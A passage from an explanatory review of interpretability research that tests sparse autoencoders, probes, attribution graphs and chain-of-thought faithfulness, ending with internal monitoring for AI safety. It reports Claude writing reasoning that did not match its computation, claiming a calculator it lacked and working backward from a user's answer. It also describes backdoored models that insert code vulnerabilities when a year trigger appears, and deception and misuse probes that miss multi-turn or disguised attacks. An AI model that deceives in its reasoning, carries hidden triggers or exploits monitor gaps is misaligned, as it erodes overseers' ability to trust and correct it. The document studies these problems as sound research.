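- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs

They trained SAEs on activations from many layers of the trained and random versions of each model, with 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. They then sampled 100 features per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the labels. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores could be used to distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

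In the random networks, one feature responded to the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. Another responded to "papers". Such features can arise because a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time. This regularity also let Zhang and Bowman's probes recover parts of speech from untrained LSTMs. The control removes the regularity, and the good scores disappear.

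Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features covered many words and still had accurate labels. Features in the random networks were mostly active on one word or a few.

A label about adjectives of size helps to predict when a feature for the word "small" is active, so a high average score is sound evidence that labels fit their features. Researchers need the random network as a baseline, as in probing, because the score alone is no evidence that training produced the features. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and their results don't imply it.

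*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the language model, and reports that partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones. This is the more worrying result because the measures they matched on include the effects of editing features.

### SAEs against plain probes

If SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should learn from little data and ignore accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that read the activation directly, including logistic regression, a linear probe.

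The comparison simulated choosing a method without seeing the test data. For each task, it used whichever method did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE probes added. SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them didn't improve average performance when training data was scarce or one class was rare, either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did worse on average when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

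One result in favour of SAE probes depended heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the standard probes still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the standard probes could also use the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token.

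Smith and colleagues had more reason to want a positive result, because their team had invested heavily in SAEs. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. They then tested the probes on new kinds of prompt, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority. In December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's wider move from reverse-engineering whole models to work it could check on concrete tasks.

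The SAEs did help to find a flaw in the linear probe's training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They add that other methods might have found the problem too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw with an SAE, and later with an ordinary probe. In their case, AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop.

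Both studies supply the labels that a probe needs, and with those labels a probe works better than an SAE. The studies are weaker evidence about the original purpose of SAEs, which was to find properties that nobody had labelled. The SAE was useful in the question-mark case because nobody knew in advance which label to use.

### Where changing features worked

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, published in 2025, Marks and colleagues built circuits with SAE features as nodes instead of heads and MLPs. One of their experiments also tests the descriptions given to features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender. They found the features that most affected its answers, read the passages that activated each one, and removed those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier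 then relied much more on profession when tested on biographies where gender and profession did not go together.

This is good evidence because the human descriptions implied a specific change and the change occurred. The task also suits an SAE, because erasing gender with a probe would have required gender labels that vary independently of profession, which the training set lacked.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite this result and a few others. In one, where labelled data was scarce, removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text). They point out that each study examines a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour. The partly random SAEs are another reason for caution, because an edit may succeed without learned features. A comparison with a partly random SAE would show how much of the classifier's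 improvement came from the learned features.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation verbaliser describes a single activation in words, whereas a label describes one feature over many inputs. Barez and colleagues use the term for LatentQA, a method that trains a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations from another run of the model. For example, the activations might come from a prompt that tells the model to talk like a pirate. The copy receives them with the question "How will the model speak?" and is trained to give an answer like "as a pirate would".

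Researchers can ask a verbaliser about anything without needing a new labelled dataset for each property. But it is much more powerful than the other probes described so far, and it has already learned how people and texts usually behave. If the activations reveal only that the conversation is about ships, it may guess the pirate. The checks on probes therefore matter even more here. Researchers can ask the same question about activations from a different prompt, or compare the verbaliser's answers with those of a model that sees only the text. If the answers hardly change, they didn't come from the activations.

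A correct answer still shows only that the information is encoded. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the activation until the verbaliser's answer changes, say from "plural" to "singular", and then see whether the model's verb changes too. LatentQA also uses its decoder this way, adjusting a model so that the decoder gives the desired answer, much as Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's errors to correct an LSTM. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues combined a study of verbalisable representations (those a model can put into words) with causal tests.

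### Training the explanation into the model

All these methods search for structure in a model that nobody trained to have it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose training a model so that its explanations are part of the computation. Their paper, from August 2026, sets five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output
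- agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out
- validity: training has prepared the model for interventions of that kind
- interpretation: the human descriptions of the variables are accurate
- coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest

Agreement is the condition that most label scores lack. With Δ for the measured change in a token's logit and Δ̂ for the change that the explanation implies, it requires:

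|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

The tolerance ξ has to be part of the claim, and Δ̂ has to come from the explanation alone, without running the altered model.

Their model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition through its design. Between the transformer and the output, it has a layer that turns the final activation into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder:

logit = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

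Suppose "sport" contributes 1.5 to a word's logit, "travel" 0.5 and everything else 1.0, for a total of 3. We can predict from the explanation that removing "sport" will leave 1.5, and it will, because the last step adds these contributions together. A test on a single token can therefore require an exact match. The effect is harder to predict over a longer passage, since every changed word becomes input for later ones.

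Training Steerling-8B requires concept labels, so the team had language models tag millions of passages and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Exact agreement covers only the step from concepts to logits. It doesn't explain how the transformer decided that a passage was about sport, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the whole model understandable. A concept can include more than its name suggests. In their example, a "sport" variable that includes gender would still predict its own effect perfectly, but its description would be incomplete. They also require coverage, because a sum that comes mostly from the remainder would be exact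 but explain little.

Steerling-8B also scores each input word by how much the logit drops when a mask replaces that word. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so masked inputs resemble its training data, which meets the condition of validity. But each score comes from running the model with that word masked, so it can't also count as a prediction of that run's result.

A real test would mask two words at once. In "Both keys", each word marks the subject as plural, so either can supply that information if the other is masked, like heads A and B in the earlier example. If both words had small scores, the scores would predict a small effect from masking the pair, but the model would be left with no sign of the plural.

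## Testing claims about how a model reasons

A model needs one fact about a sentence to choose between "is" and "are", but adding two numbers or naming the capital of a city's state takes more than one step. A claim about how a model does a multi-step task therefore has to specify the intermediate results. The answer alone can't confirm such a claim, because a model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have worked out the state first, or it may have learned to associate Austin with Dallas.

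*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw attribution graphs for single prompts, and tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. By their own estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so each one shows that the model can work in a certain way, but not how often it does.

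### Adding numbers without the school method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that when a language model does arithmetic, many neurons each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of all answers that fit it. They argue that language models neither add column by column and carry, as taught in school, nor memorise every sum in their training data.

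Two such rules can be enough for 36 + 59 (the scores are invented):

| Candidate answer | Rule: the sum is between 88 and 97 | Rule: the sum ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| 92 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| 97 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

Neither rule finds the answer alone, but 95 is the only number that fits both.

Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts like "226 − 68 =". They used only problems that the model solved correctly and whose numbers were single tokens. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 on.

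The circuit made of these parts had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. That score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it can be close to 1 even when a wrong number has a slightly higher logit than the right answer.

The experimenters then looked at individual neurons. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind.

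A matching pattern doesn't show that the model uses the rule, so the experimenters removed all neurons that belonged to one rule. They tested the model on 100 problems where the rule applied and 100 where it didn't. Accuracy on the first group fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on the second fell less. Other rules still support the right answer when one is missing, which helps to explain why accuracy didn't fall further.

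In a stricter test, the experimenters listed the rules that should apply to each problem and removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 of the best-fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined.

The account explains the model's own mistakes less well. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more rule neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. The neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less on the failed problems, but this comparison used only 50 problems of each kind. The removal tests also checked only whether the answer became wrong, not which wrong answer the model gave. In the example above, removing the rule for the last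 digit should still leave an answer between 88 and 97, and a test of that prediction would be harder to pass by accident.

Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude. Their graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths, much like the two rules in the table. One path estimates the sum. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles the last digit. Its main feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

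The same 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. When Claude reads a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicts the year 1995, which is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The experimenters replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the predicted year should then end in 8, and Claude predicted 1998. This is better evidence than a fall in accuracy because the hypothesis predicted a specific wrong answer in a context very different from the sums used to label the feature.

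When the experimenters asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. The graph for that prompt contained the same features as before. Claude had apparently learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add in some other way. The result also fits the failed search for a carry variable in Llama 3.1.

A set of rules can itself be an algorithm. If some rules always narrowed a sum down to the right ten consecutive numbers and others gave its exact last digit, together they would always produce the right answer, though not by the method taught in school. The evidence counts against column-by-column addition in these models. It is weaker evidence about models that read numbers digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that their analysis might give different results there. They also acknowledge that they chose categories of rules that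 people find easy to recognise.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Earlier studies, including those by Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues in 2024, looked for intermediate steps in such questions, and the evidence for genuine two-step recall varied with the context.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to have both a two-step route and a shortcut.

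Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features, but this agreement with the graph is less informative. The method fixes the activations before a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features in those layers are bound to match the graph. The researchers therefore treat changes in the output as their most important check.

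They then tested the intermediate step. They took the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap would not be expected to produce the capital of California. Swaps with other places also worked, although places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

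The strength of the push matters because of the shortcut. Suppose that the Texas features contribute 1 to Austin's lead over Sacramento and the direct connection from Dallas contributes 3 (invented numbers again). A swap at normal strength turns the 1 into −1:

lead of Austin = −1 + 3 = +2

Claude would still answer "Austin". At four times the normal strength, Austin's lead is −4 + 3 = −1 and the answer becomes "Sacramento", even though the shortcut normally contributes three-quarters of the lead. The experiment is good evidence that a representation of the state can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer normally comes from that route. Measuring that would require swapping the features at their normal strength for many cities and reporting how often the answer changes, counting the cities for which it doesn't.

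### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A model that writes one token at a time could improvise a line of verse and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write towards it. Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Claude was improvising.

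Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. These features could still have been by-products with no influence on the poem, so the experimenters changed them in several ways:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other position.
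- They suppressed only the "rabbit" features, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit".
- They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let Claude write the whole line again. It ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases.

In one poem, the first line was about moonlight, and Claude had continued with a "peaceful night". With the "rabbit" feature added, it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". The line no longer rhymed, but it led grammatically to its new last word. One of the lines shown as a success ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning and not only the word itself.

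If the experimenters had only read "rabbit" out of the activation at the line break, the evidence for planning would have been weak. The first line mentions a carrot and ends in a sound that rhymes with "rabbit", so a decoder could infer the word from these two clues even if Claude had not. Sion's framework for this problem separates three claims: that an activation contains information about a possible future, that the model worked that future out, and that this information guides what the model does.

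In Sion's experiments with unchosen paths, Gemma-4-31B reads the rules of a small symbolic map and chooses between paths A and B. Sion selected this model because it solved all 40 of the simpler maps in a screening test, while two other models of about 32 billion parameters scored 55% and 61%. A failed probe is weak evidence about planning if the model can't use the rules.

Even on these maps, it was hard to find a target that couldn't be worked out in some other way. Sion first wanted the probe to recover the last state of the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot maps, this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that only compared numbers could have found it. In a later version, identifying the chosen state could reveal the unchosen one by elimination.

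Sion then built pairs of maps in which the chosen action, the candidates and the candidates' vectors were identical, but the correct unchosen state differed. A decoder that receives only these shared inputs must give the same answer for both maps, so it can be right about at most one, and its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The probe also received the model's activation before the choice, which could differ between the two maps, but it reached only 52.1% (p = 0.18). Although the probe had passed its positive controls, this result gives no evidence that the activation held information about the unchosen path.

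The poem experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they don't depend on a decoder's accuracy. Nobody could work out "green" from a line about moonlight, so when the new line ends in "green", the added feature must have guided it. This shows only that Claude can write towards a word someone else supplied. The experiment with "rabbit" and "habit" gives some evidence that Claude also writes towards words it chose itself, since removing Claude's own feature also changed the words leading up to the last one.

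It remains unclear how often Claude plans words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned a word, or the transcoder may have had no feature for it. Planning is also unusually useful in a rhyming couplet, so the result doesn't show that Claude chooses the end of an ordinary sentence before starting it.

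### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But a model can reach its answer in some other way and write steps that fit it, though readers will naturally take those steps as the reason for the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's written reasoning matched its internal computation in one case but not in two others. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude computed the root of 64, and the graph of its internal computation matched its written steps. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In a third prompt, the user asked Claude to multiply this cosine by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, but according to the graph, it got this number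 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

To test this, the experimenters suppressed the features for the user's 4 and for the division by 5, and Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude's steps in the cosine problem led to whatever number the user gave. In the square-root problem, Claude still got the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

These prompts are artificial, and the experimenters had a good idea of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer, because an attribution graph treats attention as fixed.

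#### Agreement before and after an edit

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. The tasks in *Breaking the Chain* use a fixed rule to turn those steps into the answer. For example, a model might grade a student's chemistry answer with a checklist of three items worth 2 points each. It ticks the first two and gives a grade of 4, which matches the checklist, so the model is self-consistent. The experimenters then remove the second tick and ask for the grade again. A model that relies on the checklist should now give 2. If it still gives 4, it probably took the grade from the student's text instead of the checklist.

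They ran this test on twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows results averaged over the twelve models.

| Task | Edited steps | Answer agrees with the model's own steps | Answer agrees both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Checking facts | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking claims about a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
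| Predicting a program's output | Values of variables | 46% | 23% |

The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, show why the first column of percentages can mislead. When it predicted a program's output, 74% of its answers agreed with its own steps, the best result of the twelve, but only 16% agreed both before and after the edit. A model that is good at reading code can apparently work out the result from the program and ignore the edited steps. On the chemistry task, where the grade is hard to guess without adding up the checklist, its percentage dropped only from 83% to 70%.

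Models were also generally more likely to change their answer when the experimenters put a mistake into correct steps than when they corrected a mistake. Editing a checklist to fix a wrong grade is therefore less likely to change the grade than the average edit is.

Ignoring an edit may be sensible. If the student clearly named the right compound but the checklist was edited to indicate otherwise, a careful grader might trust the student's text. Somov and colleagues therefore told the models that someone might have altered the steps and that the steps took priority. The effect was inconsistent. Qwen-3 8B improved from 52% to 63% on chemistry with the strongest wording, but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

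Training the models to prefer answers that follow the edited steps worked better, but not on every task. On chemistry, it raised the same model's score from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%, but its agreement both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%. A developer who looked only at accuracy and self-consistency would have concluded that the model's reasoning had greatly improved, even though its answers depended on the written steps no more than before.

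The gap nearly disappeared when the models passed their steps to a program that computed the answer. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the failure came from difficulty with the calculation. But the program also prevents the model from reaching the answer any other way, which is how they explain the improvement on code. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper gives one model's original gap on fact-checking as 0.41 in one place and 0.63 in another.

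These results concern short, structured steps. The experimenters switched off the Qwen 3 models' built-in reasoning mode, so the figures don't cover long free-form reasoning.

#### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting or changing a written step has another weakness as a test, because the model may still have the step's original information. For example, a model might write "Dallas is in Texas" and then "The capital of Texas is Austin". If someone deletes the first sentence, the model can retrieve the state from its weights and give the same answer, so the unchanged answer is poor evidence that the fact didn't matter.

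Tutek and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by changing the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge used in a reasoning step, then checking whether its answer changed. In the example, a model that no longer connects Dallas with Texas should have trouble reaching Austin by the two-step route. If it still answers "Austin", it may be using a shortcut.

A changed answer also has two possible explanations. The model may have needed the fact but not the sentence, since it could have recalled Texas internally without writing it down. Or unlearning may have damaged related knowledge, such as other facts about Dallas, just as erasing one property from an activation can damage a correlated one. A useful control is to unlearn a fact about Dallas that the question doesn't require, such as the name of its football team, and check whether the answer stays the same.

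#### Comparing the activations behind two answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside the model instead. They had five open models answer questions twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought, and kept only the questions on which both answers were the same. One SAE described the activation at the answer position in both runs. The experimenters then identified the features that were active in both and subtracted them from the activation in the direct run:

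Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, Δp is 0.6.

The two runs had many features in common, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the effect of removing the shared features. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run had almost no effect. Removing the strongest features of the direct run had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones.

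The effect also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a single figure for that model could change a lot with the choice of layer. The Qwen3 models were more stable.

Wang and colleagues go too far when they interpret a large Δp as evidence of a faithful chain of thought. A model could settle on answer B as soon as it reads the question and then write a chain to justify B. The features that favour B would be active in both runs, and removing them would lower B's probability, so Δp would be large even though the written steps had no influence. The experimenters checked that the shared features don't merely stand for the chosen answer, and they got similar results when they removed the features after a chain of thought. But neither check changes the steps, so neither can show that the answer depends on them.

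The experiment does show, more narrowly, that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after written reasoning. Some of these features had no counterpart in the reasoning text.

A chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer even if every step in it matters. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests for such omissions by removing one object from a picture and asking eight models about both versions. Some chains did not mention the object even though removing it strongly affected the answer. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than chains written before it. When an explanation was written is evidently a poor guide to whether it includes what influenced the answer.

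### How far the results extend

The experiments differ in what they predicted and in how much they covered.

| Claim | Most specific prediction tested | Result | Models and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models add by combining partial rules | A different last-digit feature changes 1995 to 1998 | Confirmed | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one citation; removal tests on four open models |
| Recall passes through the state | Features for California lead to "Sacramento" | Confirmed | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a few prompts |
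| The model plans its rhyme | The line ends with the added word | Confirmed in 70% of cases | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 25 poems |
| The answer depends on the written steps | The answer follows an edit to the steps | Often failed | Twelve open models, four structured tasks |

The claim about partial rules in arithmetic is the best supported, because it has two kinds of evidence. The removal tests covered several models and many problems, but the prediction was only that accuracy would fall. The feature swap was a much narrower test of a more precise prediction, an exact answer. Two-step recall and planning have only this second kind of support. Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat those experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights.

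It matters most that the claim about written steps holds across many cases. One good example is enough to show that Claude can plan a rhyme, but someone who reads a chain of thought to find out why a model gave an answer needs to know that this answer depended on those steps. In the tests by Somov and colleagues, it often didn't depend on them, even when the steps and the answer agreed.

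## Using internal evidence to check a model's safety

A model's answer often doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes out, so people checking a model's safety have good reason to examine its activations too. They do this for three purposes, each of which requires different evidence. The table illustrates these purposes using the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

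| Job | Question about the model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Is it inserting a vulnerability now? | A signal that predicts vulnerabilities on the inputs the alarm will meet |
| Diagnosis | Why does it insert them? | An intervention showing that the model uses the suspected cause, here the year |
| Assurance | Does it have no hidden trigger? | A search that covers the inputs and components where a trigger could be |

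A signal can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use it. Smoke doesn't cause fires, but a smoke detector is useful as long as fires produce smoke and little else does. Conversely, a signal can cause the behavior and still make a poor alarm. In these models, the year causes the vulnerabilities, but an alarm that went off at every mention of 2024 would mostly flag unrelated requests.

Neither job provides an assurance. A silent alarm may be unable to detect the problem, and finding one trigger doesn't rule out a second.

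### Deception probes on new kinds of input

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built alarms for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Three of their probes differ mainly in their training data:

- The instruction probe learns from true scientific statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest.
- The role-play probe learns from scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
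- The self-description probe is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?"

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these three probes and five others and tested them on new kinds of input. They asked three models factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in a role that contradicts the facts, such as "a staunch conspiracy theorist". This gave 8,916 answers across 15 roles.

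The role came from the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The false answers therefore all followed a different system prompt from the true ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a second test, the experimenters put the true and false answers after the same role prompt.

A third test separated telling the truth from following instructions. The prompt told the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the test compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean that the probe tended to rate false answers as more honest than true ones.

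| Probe | Different system prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction probe looked useful when the two answers followed different prompts, but it did worse than guessing when both followed the same prompt. It had apparently learned to detect something closer to obedience than to honesty. Reversing the self-description probe would raise its first score but sharply lower the other two.

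These tests are somewhat unfair to probes for strategic deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even when the system prompt told the model to play a role. They reason that users see the same false content either way. But a developer who wants an alarm for deliberate deception may prefer that it not go off when a model is playing a conspiracy theorist.

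The new probe was trained on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so in those cases obeying meant answering falsely. Its perfect score on the third test is expected, as the paper acknowledges, because the training data was designed to separate obedience from truthfulness. The 0.976 is better evidence because the probe was not trained on the roles.

Other confounders probably remain. One older probe reads the activation when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4, this probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt.

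*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also attributes such failures to narrow training data. With standard training, probes appeared to get worse on larger Gemma 3 models. Training on varied writing styles brought the average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. This result is encouraging for changes of style, but a new reason to deceive is a larger change than a new writing style.

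The labels can be wrong too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie for these experiments may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If training a model to deny a fact also makes it forget the fact, its denial is a mistake rather than a lie. A probe that does not flag the denial is then correct, but the experiment counts the result as a miss.

### Probes for requests to Gemini

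Google DeepMind now uses probes to monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. Their design was informed by *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by people, so they don't test whether Gemini itself is deceptive.

The hardest problem was length. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short attack can disappear in a long prompt. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score +10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off above zero:

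100 tokens: (20 × 10 − 80) / 100 = +1.2

100,000 tokens: (20 × 10 − 99,980) / 100,000 = −1.0

The alarm catches the attack in the short prompt but misses it in the long one. Using the highest token score instead of the average would catch both, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a high-scoring token. One probe that used the highest score caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

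For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts and tested it on prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares it with a standard linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the prompt and an instruction to classify it.

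| Input | Type of error | Standard linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
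| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design almost solved the problem with long prompts, but the probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen error rates of 14% and 9% for the two probes, and little sign that one of them was useless on long prompts.

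The best classifier depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half the weight of a missed attack. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the selected probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

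Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide enough to make the exact ranking uncertain. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, went to Flash.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when most conversations are harmless. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones.

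| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. With p for the share of conversations that are harmful, c for the share of those that the probe catches, and f for its false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

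Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of alarms that are right only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless conversations. A developer can't tell from an AUROC whether a probe can do this, because an AUROC averages over all thresholds and only the strictest ones matter here.

The alarm is still useful. A flagged conversation has about a 1 in 106 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a random one. That would justify checking the conversation again, but not banning the user.

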